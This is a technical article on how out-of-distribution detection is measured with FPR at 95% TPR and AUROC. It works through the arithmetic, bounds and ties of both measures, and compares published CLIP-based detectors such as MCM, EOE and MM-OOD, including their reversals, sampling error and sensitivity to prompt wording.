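# Measuring out-of-distribution detection in large multimodal models with FPR at 95% TPR and AUROC

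## Out-of-distribution detection and its two standard measures

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes on a classifier's list. A classifier with ten animal classes will give a photograph of a bicycle one of those ten labels, and a detector should flag the photograph before anyone relies on the label. Researchers call an input in-distribution (ID) when its true class is on the list and out-of-distribution (OoD) when it is not. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give two examples in their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A diagnostic system without such a detector will misjudge an unknown disease, and a self-driving car should hand control to a human when it meets an unknown scene.

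Papers on out-of-distribution detection usually report two measures of a detector's performance. One is the false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate (FPR@95), where lower is better. The other is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), where higher is better. The two usually improve together, but they can rank two detectors differently, and a single detector can look excellent on one and useless on the other. A large multimodal model (LMM), such as GPT-4o, takes images and text as input and answers in text. These discrepancies can be more extreme when the detector is an LMM and the score is a confidence number that it writes in its answer. The arithmetic behind the two measures explains much of this.

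### A list, a score and a threshold

The user fixes the list of classes in advance. For each input x, the detector computes a detection score s(x), and a higher score means that the input is more likely ID. The user sets a threshold γ. If the score is at least γ, the detector accepts the input and the system keeps the classifier's label. Otherwise, the detector flags the input and the system does not label it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective*, describe the same rule using a "reject region", the set of inputs for which the classifier gives no prediction.

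Many quantities can serve as the score. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the classifier's largest softmax value. The softmax function turns the raw numbers from the classifier's last layer, one per class, into positive values that sum to one. The largest value is a poor measure of confidence, since it averaged 91% when Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits. But real digits tended to receive even higher values, so the score still worked for detection, with an AUROC of 90% for digits against noise.

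A score's literal value does not have to be meaningful, as long as the scores put inputs in the right order. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) lists as an advantage of AUROC that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves it unchanged. For example, if all scores are positive, taking their logarithms does not change AUROC. FPR@95 is also unchanged, because the threshold can be transformed in the same way. Rounding, however, can give two inputs with different scores the same score, and both measures are sensitive to such ties.

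### Outside which distribution?

"Distribution" has a plain meaning for a classifier trained on one fixed dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a network on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They used the CIFAR-10 test images as ID inputs and pictures of scenes from another dataset, SUN, as OoD inputs. The classes the network could choose from were the same as those in its training data, so it made no difference which of the two "distribution" referred to.

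CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text without generating any text, has learned from so many web images that few everyday objects can be new to it. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that the older definitions of OoD detection no longer describe the task. They define an OoD input as one that belongs to none of the ID class names the user supplies, regardless of CLIP's pretraining data or its ability to generalise. In *Reflexive Guidance*, Kim, Lee and Hwang (2024) apply this definition to LMMs, which they call large vision-language models. Their prompt lists the ID class names and asks for a confidence value for each. An image is OoD if its true label is not on that list.

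With the same model weights, the same photograph of a bicycle is ID if the prompt lists "bicycle" as an option and OoD if it doesn't. The model may well recognise the bicycle in both cases. Kim and colleagues found that their models could answer with the correct label of an OoD image even though the label was not among the options. The model must therefore compare the content of the image with the list and express the result as a number, and unfamiliarity is no longer the main source of difficulty.

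The difficulty of the comparison depends on the images. Benchmarks divide OoD images into near-OoD, which are semantically close to the ID classes, and far-OoD, which are semantically distant from them. Of the datasets Lu and colleagues name, SSB-Hard and NINCO are near-OoD, and iNaturalist and OpenImage-O are far-OoD.

An image of a listed class counts as ID even when the classifier gets it wrong. If a photograph shows a listed breed of dog and the classifier names another breed, a detector that flags the image is still marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues object that a user concerned with safety would want this image flagged. Their experiments show that including or excluding misclassified images can reverse a comparison between detectors. With all validation images as ID inputs, the FPR@95 of the softmax score was 27.54% worse than that of GradNorm, a later method that computes its score from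 the model's gradients. With only the correctly classified images as ID inputs, the softmax score was 16.55% better. Kim and colleagues follow the convention of counting all images of listed classes as ID, and so do the definitions below.

Miyai and colleagues describe a related task for LMMs called Unsolvable Problem Detection. The model should decline to answer a multiple-choice question about an image if the correct answer is missing from the options or the question does not fit the image. Evaluators count correct answers on the solvable questions and correct refusals on the others. FPR@95 and AUROC do not apply because they need a numerical score for every input, and this task does not use scores.

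### TPR, FPR and the ROC curve

Take a test set with n ID inputs and m OoD inputs. By the usual convention the ID inputs are the positive class. At a threshold γ:

TPR(γ) = (number of ID inputs with s ≥ γ) / n

FPR(γ) = (number of OoD inputs with s ≥ γ) / m

The true-positive rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector rightly accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of OoD inputs that it wrongly accepts. A false positive is therefore a missed OoD input, not a false alarm. The survey by Lu and colleagues, however, describes FPR@95 as a propensity for false alarms, which fits the opposite convention, where OoD inputs are the positives.

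Zhu and colleagues count an input that scores exactly γ as accepted when they compute the rates, although their rejection rule would flag it. This choice affects at most one input if all scores differ, but if four hundred inputs score exactly γ, it changes how all of them are classified.

Each threshold gives one operating point, the pair (FPR, TPR). When the threshold is above every score, the detector accepts nothing and the point is (0, 0). Lowering the threshold can only add accepted inputs, so neither rate ever falls, and the point reaches (1, 1) once the threshold is below every score. The ROC curve plots these points with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical axis, and joins neighbouring points with straight lines. A perfect detector's curve passes through the top left corner, where the detector accepts every ID input and no OoD input. A score that carries no information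 about whether an input is ID or OoD gives a curve near the diagonal.

FPR@95 is the horizontal position at which the curve gets to a height of 0.95:

FPR@95 = FPR(γ₉₅), where γ₉₅ is the highest threshold with TPR(γ₉₅) ≥ 0.95

The threshold γ₉₅ depends only on the ID scores. The evaluator then counts how many OoD inputs score at or above it. A finite test set may have no threshold with a TPR of exactly 95%, and evaluation programs differ in how they handle this.

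AUROC is the area under the whole curve:

AUROC = ∫ TPR d(FPR), with FPR running from 0 to 1

It also has a reading that makes no mention of thresholds. Let S be the score of a randomly chosen ID input and E the score of a randomly chosen OoD input. Then

AUROC = P(S > E) + ½ P(S = E)

AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OoD input, with a tie counting as half. When no two scores are equal, this follows from lowering the threshold past the inputs one at a time. Each of the n ID inputs raises the curve by 1/n, and each of the m OoD inputs moves it right by 1/m, which adds a column of area under the curve. The column's height is the current TPR, which is the share of ID inputs that score higher than that OoD input. The total area of the m columns is therefore the share of all n × m pairs in which the ID input has the higher score.

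TPR is the share of ID inputs the detector accepts, and FPR is the share of OoD inputs it accepts, so neither depends on the proportion of OoD inputs in the test set. Accuracy does, which is why Hendrycks and Gimpel rejected it for this purpose. If 99 of every 100 inputs are ID, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate, even though its FPR is 100% and its AUROC is 50%.

### Where the pair came from

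*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with naming "out-of-distribution detection" and showing how to evaluate such detectors in deep learning. They used AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), but not FPR@95. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that really are positive. It depends on the mix of the two groups in the test set, so they had to report AUPR twice, once with each group as the positive class, and list a random detector's score beside each value.

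A year later, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) added FPR at 95% TPR to the two earlier measures in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, which proposed a detector named ODIN. ODIN divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax and shifts each image very slightly in the direction that raises its top softmax value, which can raise that value more for ID images than for OoD images. The abstract reports that, for one classifier and one pair of datasets, ODIN cut FPR at 95% TPR from 34.7% to 4.3%. On the same pair, AUROC rose from 95.3% to 99.1%. Both measures are computed from the same ID and OoD scores, but FPR fell about eightfold while AUROC rose by slightly less than four points.

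Their table also has a "detection error" column, which averages the FPR and the share of ID inputs rejected at 95% TPR. Since that share is always 5%, the column restates FPR@95 on another scale. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (DeVries and Taylor, 2018) already refers to the "established metrics" for the task and cites both earlier papers for them. Kim and colleagues (2024) describe AUROC and FPR@95 as two commonly used metrics and use them to evaluate LMMs' detection ability.

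### Twenty ID inputs and ten OoD inputs

The two measures can rank two detectors in opposite orders, even on a test set of only 20 ID inputs and 10 OoD inputs. In this example, each detector gives every input a different score. Detector A scores 18 ID inputs above every OoD input and the other 2 below every OoD input. Detector B scores 5 OoD inputs below every ID input and the other 5 in the middle of the ID scores, with 10 ID inputs above them and 10 below.

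| Detector | Order of the inputs, highest score first | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 ID, 10 OoD, 2 ID | 90% | 100% |
| B | 10 ID, 5 OoD, 10 ID, 5 OoD | 75% | 50% |

Pairing each of the 20 ID inputs with each of the 10 OoD inputs gives 200 pairs. Under detector A, the 18 high ID inputs outscore all 10 OoD inputs, which gives 180 pairs, and the 2 low ones outscore none, so AUROC is 180/200, or 90%. Under detector B, all 20 ID inputs outscore the 5 lowest OoD inputs, which gives 100 pairs, and 10 ID inputs outscore the 5 in the middle, which gives another 50, so AUROC is 150/200, or 75%.

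For FPR@95, the detector must accept 95% of the 20 ID inputs, or 19. Detector A can accept 18 without accepting any OoD inputs. To accept one more, its threshold has to drop below all 10 OoD inputs, so its FPR@95 is 100%. Detector B can accept 19 ID inputs with its threshold still above the 5 lowest OoD inputs. It wrongly accepts the other 5, which are in the middle of the ranking, so its FPR@95 is 50%.

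Detector A is clearly better by AUROC, while detector B is clearly better by FPR@95. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale for AUROC, which they called debatable, on which "excellent" starts at 90%. A detector with an AUROC of 90% can still accept every OoD input at the threshold where it accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

Both measures can be computed from the share of OoD inputs that outscore each ID input. For detector A, this share is 0% for 18 ID inputs and 100% for the other 2. For detector B, it is 0% for 10 ID inputs and 50% for the other 10. The mean share is 10% for A and 25% for B, and AUROC is one minus this mean. FPR@95 is the share for the ID input ranked 19th from the top, which is 100% for A and 50% for B. The two measures rank the detectors differently because AUROC is based on the mean of the shares and FPR@95 is a high percentile of them.

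A's result depends heavily on the 95% requirement. If only 90% of the ID inputs had to be accepted, A would let no OoD inputs through, while B would still let through half of them.

The choice of positive class also affects FPR@95, but not AUROC. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that AUROC stays the same if we reverse the sign of every score and treat the OoD inputs as positive, because P(S > E) = P(−E > −S). With OoD as the positive class, FPR@95 becomes the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches at least 95% of the OoD inputs, which here means all 10. Detector A then flags its 2 low ID inputs, for an FPR@95 of 10%, and Detector B flags the 10 ID inputs below its middle group, for 50%. Under that convention, A is better on both measures.

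### How far apart the two numbers can be

The two measures constrain each other, and the shares just described give the exact limits. Let F be the FPR@95, and assume there are no ties. If the ID inputs are listed from highest score to lowest, the share of OoD inputs that outscore each one never decreases down the list, and it equals F at the 95% point.

At least 95% of ID inputs score at or above the threshold, so for each of them, the share of OOD inputs that score higher is at most F, the FPR at 95% TPR. For the remaining ID inputs, which make up at most 5%, that share is at most 1. The average share across all ID inputs is therefore at most 0.95F + 0.05. AUROC is one minus this average, so it is at least 0.95(1 − F).

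In the other direction, the ID input at the 95% point and all those below it make up more than 5% of the total, and for each of them the share is at least F. The average is at least 0.05F, so AUROC is at most 1 − 0.05F. Together:

0.95(1 − F) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − 0.05F

On a ROC plot, the same limits form two rectangles that contain the curve. The true positive rate is between 0 and 0.95 to the left of F and between 0.95 and 1 to the right.

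| FPR@95 | Lowest possible AUROC | Highest possible AUROC, no ties |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 71.25% | 98.75% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 97.5% |
| 75% | 23.75% | 96.25% |
| 100% | 0% | 95% |

The AUROC cannot reach the upper limit in the last row, where FPR@95 is 100%, because the ROC curve stays below a TPR of 95% until the FPR reaches 100%. The area under the curve is therefore less than 95%. The maximum is even lower in a small test set. With 20 ID inputs, the largest TPR below 95% is 90%, so the AUROC can be at most 90%, which is the value for detector A.

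A low FPR@95 guarantees a fairly high AUROC, but a high FPR@95 rules out few AUROC values. For a given AUROC, FPR@95 is at most 20 × (1 − AUROC). This limit is 20% at an AUROC of 99% and 60% at 97%, and at 95% or below there is no limit. An AUROC of 90%, respectable by most standards, is compatible with any FPR@95 from about 5% to 100%.

Such disagreements between the two measures occur in practice, and they predate LMM detectors. Liang and colleagues tested the softmax score on a residual network trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with a hundred classes. Against iSUN, a set of photographs of scenes, FPR@95 was 82.7% and AUROC was 72.8%. Against images of Gaussian noise, FPR@95 was 99.2% and AUROC was 84.3%. Noise was therefore easier to detect than scenes by AUROC but harder by FPR@95. For a different network trained on the same hundred classes, AUROC was nearly equal against cropped ImageNet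 pictures (83.0%) and uniform noise (83.2%), but FPR@95 was 67.8% for the pictures and 88.3% for the noise.

The Gaussian result resembles detector A on a larger scale. On average, about 16% of the noise images outscore a CIFAR-100 image, while 99.2% outscore the CIFAR-100 image at the 95% point. These numbers closely fit, but do not prove, a pattern in which all the noise images score within a narrow band, with roughly 84% of the CIFAR-100 images above it and 16% below.

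### What ties change

The limits so far assume that no two inputs share a score. This assumption is usually harmless for a classifier's softmax values, which have many decimal places, but it fails when the detector can produce only a few distinct scores.

Consider a group of inputs that all have the same score, a of them ID and b of them OoD. No threshold can separate them, so when the threshold passes their score the operating point jumps. It moves to the right by b/m and up by a/n in a single step. The ROC curve joins the two ends of the jump with a straight line, and the area under that line is a trapezoid. If y is the TPR before the jump, the trapezoid has the area

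(b/m) × (y + a/(2n))

Multiplying this area by n × m gives a count of pairs, b × (ny) + ½ab. The first term counts the pairs of an ID input from above the group and one of the b OoD inputs, which earn full credit because the ID input scores higher. The second term is half of the a × b tied pairs. Drawing a straight line across a tie is therefore equivalent to giving half credit for each tied pair. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (2019) states this rule in terms of chance, with ties resolved at random so that each side gets half of them on average. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Optimal Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves* (2022) relies on the same fact in a proof, where replacing the curve across a tie with its average height leaves the area unchanged because the curve is straight there.

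In the extreme case the score takes only two values, high and low. One threshold does all the separating, and it has one operating point (f, t), where f is its FPR and t its TPR. The ROC curve consists of two straight lines, from (0, 0) to (f, t) and from there to (1, 1). The area under them is a triangle plus a trapezoid:

AUROC = ft/2 + (1 − f)(1 + t)/2 = (1 + t − f)/2

Counting pairs gives the same result. The ID input scores high and the OoD input scores low with probability t(1 − f). The two tie with probability tf + (1 − t)(1 − f). Adding half of the tie probability to t(1 − f) gives (1 + t − f)/2.

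The formula averages t, the share of ID inputs accepted, and 1 − f, the share of OoD inputs flagged. Hendrycks and Gimpel, like many since, call AUROC threshold-independent. That description is uninformative for a two-valued score, which has only one threshold, because AUROC is then the average success rate at that threshold.

On such a score, a small change in t can affect FPR@95 far more than AUROC. If t is at least 95%, the one useful threshold accepts enough ID inputs, and FPR@95 is f. If t is lower, only the threshold that accepts every input reaches 95% TPR, so FPR@95 is 100% regardless of f. For example, when f is 2%, lowering t from 95% to 94% reduces AUROC from 96.5% to 96% but raises FPR@95 from 2% to 100%.

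The second of these results also exceeds the upper limit in the table above, which keeps AUROC below 95% when FPR@95 is 100%. This happens because the straight line across the tie raises the curve above a TPR of 0.95 before the right-hand edge, although no actual threshold produces those points. Replacing the flat line in the rectangle argument with a sloping one raises the upper limit from 1 − 0.05F to 1 − 0.025F, which is 97.5% when F is 100%, and leaves the lower limit unchanged. If an evaluation counts only thresholds that the scores provide, an FPR@95 of 100% can therefore occur with an AUROC between 95% and 97.5%, but only when scores are tied.

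## CLIP detectors, whose scores are continuous

CLIP's scores have many decimal places, so FPR@95 and AUROC apply to a CLIP detector just as they do to a classifier's softmax values. The two measures still disagree about some CLIP detectors, and since ties between scores are rare, something else must cause the disagreement. OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, later serves as a baseline for chat models such as GPT-4o.

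### From class names to a score

*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai et al., 2022) introduced Maximum Concept Matching (MCM), a detector that needs a trained CLIP model and the ID class names but no training images. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million image-text pairs. Each encoder outputs a vector, and training brings the vectors of a matching image and text close together.

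MCM puts each class name into the sentence "this is a photo of a ⟨name⟩" and encodes the sentence, which it has to do only once per list. It then encodes the test image and computes sᵢ, the cosine of the angle between the image vector and the vector of class i. It applies a softmax to the K similarities, and the largest resulting value is the detection score:

MCM(x) = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

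A higher temperature τ makes the K values more equal. Ming and colleagues set τ to 1 in nearly all their experiments. If the detector accepts the image, the class with the highest similarity becomes the image's label.

CLIP's similarities differ little from class to class. In a test with 100 ImageNet classes, Ming and colleagues estimated the 95% threshold for the largest raw similarity at about 0.26, while an OoD image's second-best class came to about 0.23. When the differences are this small and τ is 1, the score is approximately

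MCM(x) ≈ exp(s_max − s̄) / K

where s_max is the largest similarity and s̄ the average over all K classes. MCM thus measures how far the best class stands above the average class. An OoD image that slightly resembles every class name can have a high s_max, but its s̄ is high too, so its score stays low.

This correction matters most for long lists. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as the ID list, the softmax cut the average FPR@95 over four OoD datasets from 69.08% to 42.74% and raised AUROC from 83.59% to 90.77%. On a list of 37 pet breeds, s_max alone did better, with an FPR@95 of 0.14% against 1.70% for MCM.

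The approximation also implies that with 100 classes, all the scores lie near 1/100, and the threshold in the test above was about 0.011. Ties are still rare, because neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are less than a billionth apart, so a range of 0.001 holds about a million different values. But rounding the scores to two decimals would give nearly every image a score of 0.01, and AUROC would drop to about 50%.

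### Agreement on ImageNet

Ming and colleagues tested MCM on two sizes of CLIP, with the 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID. Their OoD images came from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes) and Texture (surfaces and patterns), excluding any classes that overlap with the ID classes.

| OoD dataset | CLIP-B/16: FPR@95 | CLIP-B/16: AUROC | CLIP-L/14: FPR@95 | CLIP-L/14: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
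| iNaturalist | 30.91% | 94.61% | 28.38% | 94.95% |
| SUN | 37.59% | 92.57% | 29.00% | 94.14% |
| Places | 44.69% | 89.77% | 35.42% | 92.00% |
| Texture | 57.77% | 86.11% | 59.88% | 84.88% |
| Average | 42.74% | 90.77% | 38.17% | 91.49% |

In this table, FPR at 95% TPR and AUROC rank the four datasets in the same order of difficulty for each model. By both measures, the larger model, CLIP-L/14, is better on iNaturalist, SUN and Places and worse on Texture.

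The two measures agree because the score distributions have similar shapes on all four datasets, so a shift in scores that raises AUROC usually lowers FPR@95 too. Their definitions don't guarantee this agreement, since an FPR@95 of 42.74% is compatible with any AUROC from about 54% to 98%.

Even so, the absolute values give different impressions of the smaller model. Its AUROC of 90.77% is "excellent" on Hendrycks and Gimpel's rough scale, yet at the 95% TPR threshold it accepts more than four in ten OoD images. Detection is much easier with fewer ID classes. With ten ImageNet classes, the average FPR@95 was 0.33% and the average AUROC was 99.78%.

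### Curves that cross

Dai, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used a language model to supply CLIP with descriptions of each class's visual features, such as a goldfish's long, flowing tail. Some descriptions were wrong, such as a featherless head for "hen". Adding all the descriptions raised classification accuracy on ImageNet from 64.05% to 68.03%, but it also raised FPR@95 from 42.74% to 48.99%, because the descriptions made OoD images more similar to the ID classes as well.

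Their full method therefore filters the descriptions. It samples several lists of features for a class and uses each list to retrieve 50 images from a pool of 50,000. It keeps the descriptions only if at least half of the lists retrieve nearly the same images. An object detector also names the things in the test image, and the method compares these names with the class texts. On average, the full method beat MCM on both measures, with an FPR at 95% TPR of 37.71% and an AUROC of 91.43% for CLIP-B/16, and 34.43% and 92.22% for CLIP-L/14.

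Their individual comparisons are less uniform. In each row below, one detector has the higher AUROC but the other has the lower FPR@95.

| OoD dataset and model | Better by AUROC | Better by FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|
| Places, CLIP-L/14 | MCM: AUROC 92.00%, FPR@95 35.42% | Full method: AUROC 91.77%, FPR@95 33.13% |
| SUN, CLIP-B/16 | MCM: AUROC 92.57%, FPR@95 37.59% | Object names without descriptions: AUROC 91.56%, FPR@95 37.39% |

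Such a reversal is possible only if the two ROC curves cross. If one curve were at or above the other everywhere, its AUROC would be at least as high and its FPR at 95% TPR would be no higher. On Places, the full method's FPR at 95% TPR is 2.29 points lower than MCM's, but its AUROC is also 0.23 points lower, so its curve must run below MCM's somewhere else.

The FPR on Places, averaged over all TPR levels, is one minus AUROC, or 8.23% for the full method and 8.00% for MCM. The published figures are not enough to locate where the ROC curves cross. If MCM has the lower FPR at stricter thresholds, it could be the better choice for a user who needs to accept only 80% of ID images, even though the full method is better at 95%.

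*Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports a wider reversal. A set of pet breeds was split at random into 18 ID and 19 OoD breeds. Scoring images by their largest raw similarity gave a better AUROC than MCM (88.49% against 84.88%) but a worse FPR@95 (65.66% against 63.92%). Both scores used the same encoders and images, so the softmax alone caused the reversal.

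FPR@95 and AUROC can also rank two detectors differently on average even when they agree on every dataset. Ming and colleagues compared MCM with MOS, an earlier detector that requires training on the ID images. MOS was better by both measures on iNaturalist, and MCM with CLIP-B/16 was better by both on SUN, Places and Texture. Averaged over the four datasets, MOS was better on FPR@95 (39.97% against 42.74%) and MCM on AUROC (90.77% against 90.11%). On iNaturalist, MOS led by 21.6 points of FPR@95, enough to outweigh its deficits on the other three datasets, but by only 3.5 points of AUROC, which was not enough.

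A detector's threshold depends only on the ID images, so it is the same for all four OoD datasets. The average FPR@95 therefore equals the FPR@95 on a pooled test set in which each dataset has equal weight. A different mix of OoD images could change which detector has the lowest FPR@95.

Some apparent reversals between AUROC and FPR@95 come from misprints. With ten ImageNet classes as ID, Dai and colleagues list an AUROC of 98.31% for MCM, but the original paper has 98.71%. The lower figure makes a method that uses unfiltered descriptions (98.65%) seem better than MCM on AUROC but worse on FPR@95, when MCM is better on both by the original figure.

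### Adding names of outlier classes

Cao and colleagues ran their comparisons to test a detector of their own, Envisioning Outlier Exposure (EOE). MCM gives CLIP only the ID names to choose from. EOE adds L names of classes that are not on the list, which a language model, GPT-3.5, suggests from the ID names alone. The softmax then runs over all K + L names and gives each name a value p:

EOE(x) = max(p over ID names) − β × max(p over outlier names)

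An image that closely matches an outlier name loses some of its score. The weight β was 0.25 in the main experiments.

For far-OoD detection, GPT-3.5 groups the ID classes into broad categories and then lists 500 classes that look similar to these categories but are unrelated to them. For near-OoD detection, it lists three look-alikes for each ID class. The suggestions don't have to include the real OoD classes. In one test, images of steam locomotives matched the suggested name "submarine" best, which was enough to lower their scores. Cao and colleagues repeated the suggestion step three times and averaged the results.

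On far-OoD tasks with four specialised ID datasets (birds, cars, food and pets), EOE cut the average FPR@95 from MCM's 2.68% to 0.21% and raised AUROC from 99.40% to 99.92%. With the 1,000 ImageNet classes, FPR@95 fell from 42.77% to 30.09% and AUROC rose from 90.77% to 92.96%. The exception was Texture, where AUROC fell from 86.11% to 85.64% even though FPR@95 improved slightly, from 57.85% to 57.53%.

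The best β can also depend on the measure. In the near-OoD test with ten ImageNet classes as ID, raising β from 0.25 to 0.5 lowered FPR@95 from 4.20% to 4.00% but also lowered AUROC from 99.09% to 98.84%.

*Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) introduced MM-OOD, which uses a multimodal model, LLaVA-1.5, to suggest names. For near-OoD tasks, MM-OOD gives LLaVA each class name and the image closest to that class's average CLIP vector. This did not work for far-OoD tasks, because the images kept LLaVA's suggestions too close to the ID classes. For those tasks, MM-OOD first collects suggestions from text alone and picks one that is unlike the ID classes. Stable Diffusion then generates an image of it, which LLaVA uses to suggest more names.

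The score is the same as EOE's, again with β = 0.25. LLaVA supplies only names, and CLIP still computes the numbers, so the scores remain continuous. (Kim and colleagues' Reflexive Guidance instead asks the model for outlier classes that fit the test image itself.)

The near-OoD test uses two groups of ImageNet classes, one of ten and one of twenty, chosen so that each class in the larger group resembles a class in the smaller one. Each group serves once as ID and once as OoD. The results below list FPR@95 first, then AUROC.

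| Reported by | Detector | Ten classes as ID | Twenty classes as ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ming and colleagues | MCM | 5.00% / 98.71% | 12.91% / 98.09% |
| Cao and colleagues | MCM | 5.00% / 98.71% | 17.40% / 97.87% |
| Cao and colleagues | EOE | 4.20% / 99.09% | 13.93% / 98.10% |
| Xu and colleagues | MCM | 5.72% / 98.61% | 9.05% / 98.39% |
| Xu and colleagues | EOE | 7.01% / 98.47% | 6.37% / 98.83% |
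| Xu and colleagues | MM-OOD | 3.84% / 98.97% | 5.18% / 98.97% |

MM-OOD is the best of the five detectors that Xu and colleagues ran on this test. The table omits two of them. Comparisons across papers are much less reliable. With twenty classes as ID, MCM has an FPR@95 of 12.91%, 17.40% or 9.05%, depending on who ran it. MCM has no random step, so the setups must have differed, perhaps in the sample of images. The spread of 8.35 points is larger than EOE's gain over MCM in either of the later papers. AUROC varies by only about half a point over the same three runs, so the discrepancy is easy to miss.

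MM-OOD's far-OoD results are weaker evidence. On the four specialised ID datasets, with twelve outlier names per class, its average FPR@95 was 1.43%, against 1.65% for EOE with LLaVA and 1.59% for the largest raw similarity, which needs no outlier names. (The paper's text gives MM-OOD's average as 4.33%, but that is its figure for iNaturalist alone.) On the full ImageNet list, MM-OOD's best result was an FPR@95 of 57.34% and an AUROC of 83.83%. This was slightly better than EOE in the same setup but far worse than the 42.74% and 90.77% that Ming and colleagues had reported for plain MCM.

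### How many images is half a point?

Many of these results have an AUROC close to 100%, which leaves little room for improvement. Even an AUROC of 99.9% allows an FPR@95 of up to 2%. Gains in this range look small, so it helps to read AUROC as a distance from 100%. EOE's rise from 99.40% to 99.92% means that the share of wrongly ordered pairs of ID and OoD images fell from 0.60% to 0.08%.

FPR@95 makes such gains more visible, but it can make a few images look like progress. With Food-101, a dataset of 101 dishes, as ID and four outlier names per class, Xu and colleagues report that MM-OOD lowered FPR@95 from EOE's 2.14% to 1.63%. AUROC rose from 99.51% to 99.64%. Whether the half-point drop means anything depends on the number of OoD images, m. If the threshold is fixed, the number of wrongly accepted images follows a binomial distribution, and the standard error of the FPR is

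SE = √(F(1 − F)/m)

where F is the FPR. Cao and colleagues drew 10,000 images each from iNaturalist, SUN and Places. In a set of that size, the two rates correspond to 214 and 163 wrongly accepted images. The standard errors are 0.14 and 0.13 points, or 0.19 points for the difference if the two counts are independent, so the drop of 0.51 points is about 2.7 standard errors. In a set of 1,000 images, the same rates would mean about 21 and 16 images, and the difference of five images would be less than one standard error.

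The counts are not independent, because both detectors run on the same images. The standard error of their difference depends on how many images one detector accepts and the other flags. It is about 7 images if MM-OOD flags everything that EOE flags plus 51 more, and about 19 if the two detectors never accept the same OoD image. Papers rarely publish this number, although it would allow a much more precise comparison.

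The near-OoD test is smaller. With the ten-class group as ID, every FPR@95 in Cao and colleagues' main comparison is a multiple of 0.1%, as it would be with 1,000 OoD images (twenty classes with 50 ImageNet validation images each). If so, EOE reduces the number of OoD images mistaken for ID from MCM's 50 (5.00%) to 42 (4.20%). That difference of 8 images has a standard error of about 9 if the counts are independent.

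The threshold adds its own error, since it comes from a finite set of ID images. Ten classes would supply 500, so the 25 or so lowest-scoring ID images determine it. With n ID images, an approximate formula for the total error is

SE² ≈ F(1 − F)/m + r² × 0.95 × 0.05/n

where r is the amount by which FPR changes per unit of TPR at the 95% point. If F is 5% and r is 1, the standard error grows from 0.7 points to 1.2. A flatter curve has a larger r and makes the threshold matter even more.

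Larger differences easily exceed sampling error. The binomial standard error on 10,000 images is at most half a percentage point, so sampling does not explain EOE's drop in FPR@95 on iNaturalist from 30.92% to 12.29% with the full ImageNet list. Dai and colleagues' results contain two reversals. The FPR@95 reversal on Places is a difference of 229 images, about 3.4 standard errors even if the counts are independent. The one on SUN is a difference of only 20 images, with a standard error of up to 68 images under the same assumption, so FPR@95 gives no reason to prefer either detector on SUN.

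Sampling error is not the only source of variation. Xu and colleagues give a second set of averages for Food-101, using four outlier names per class, in which EOE's FPR@95 is 2.75% and MM-OOD's is 2.28%. MM-OOD's two averages, 1.63% and 2.28%, differ by 0.65 percentage points, more than the difference between MM-OOD and EOE in either comparison.

### The wording of the prompt

A CLIP detector's scores also depend on the wording of its text prompts, which an image classifier doesn't have. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, studied detectors that compare an image with ID prompts and with general OoD prompts such as "an unrelated object". These detectors were little harmed by common kinds of image noise but were highly sensitive to how the prompts were phrased. Testing on more images would not remove the uncertainty that comes from prompt wording,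 because a new wording changes the scores of all images at once.

When Ming and colleagues averaged the text vectors from five sentence templates, including "a blurry photo of a ⟨name⟩", the average FPR@95 on ImageNet fell from 38.17% to 35.23%. A set of 80 templates did slightly worse than the five. This 2.94-point gain from wording alone is about 79% as large as the 3.74-point gain that Dai and colleagues got over the same baseline with descriptions, retrieval and an object detector. A fair comparison of two detectors therefore has to use the same templates for both.

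The wording of the request for outlier names also affects results. When Cao and colleagues asked for arbitrary or visually dissimilar classes instead of look-alikes, EOE's FPR@95 in the ten-class test rose from 4.2% to 5.3%. Replacing GPT-3.5 with LLaMA2-7B or Claude 2 lowered FPR@95 by at most seven images per 1,000 OoD images, but also lowered AUROC.

Training can replace part of the handwritten prompt. *Intra-Image Mining and Symmetric Maximum Concept Matching for Few Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Fang and Xue, AAAI 2026) presents a CLIP detector that learns the context around each class name from a few labelled ID images. It divides each image into patches and fits the class prompts to the patches that match the class best. It uses the next-best patches in place of OoD images to train a set of negative prompts. With 16 labelled images per class, the detector reached an average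 FPR@95 of 21.37% and an AUROC of 95.27% on the full ImageNet list, compared with 42.74% and 90.77% for MCM, which uses no labelled images. On Texture, FPR@95 fell from 57.77% to 33.82%.

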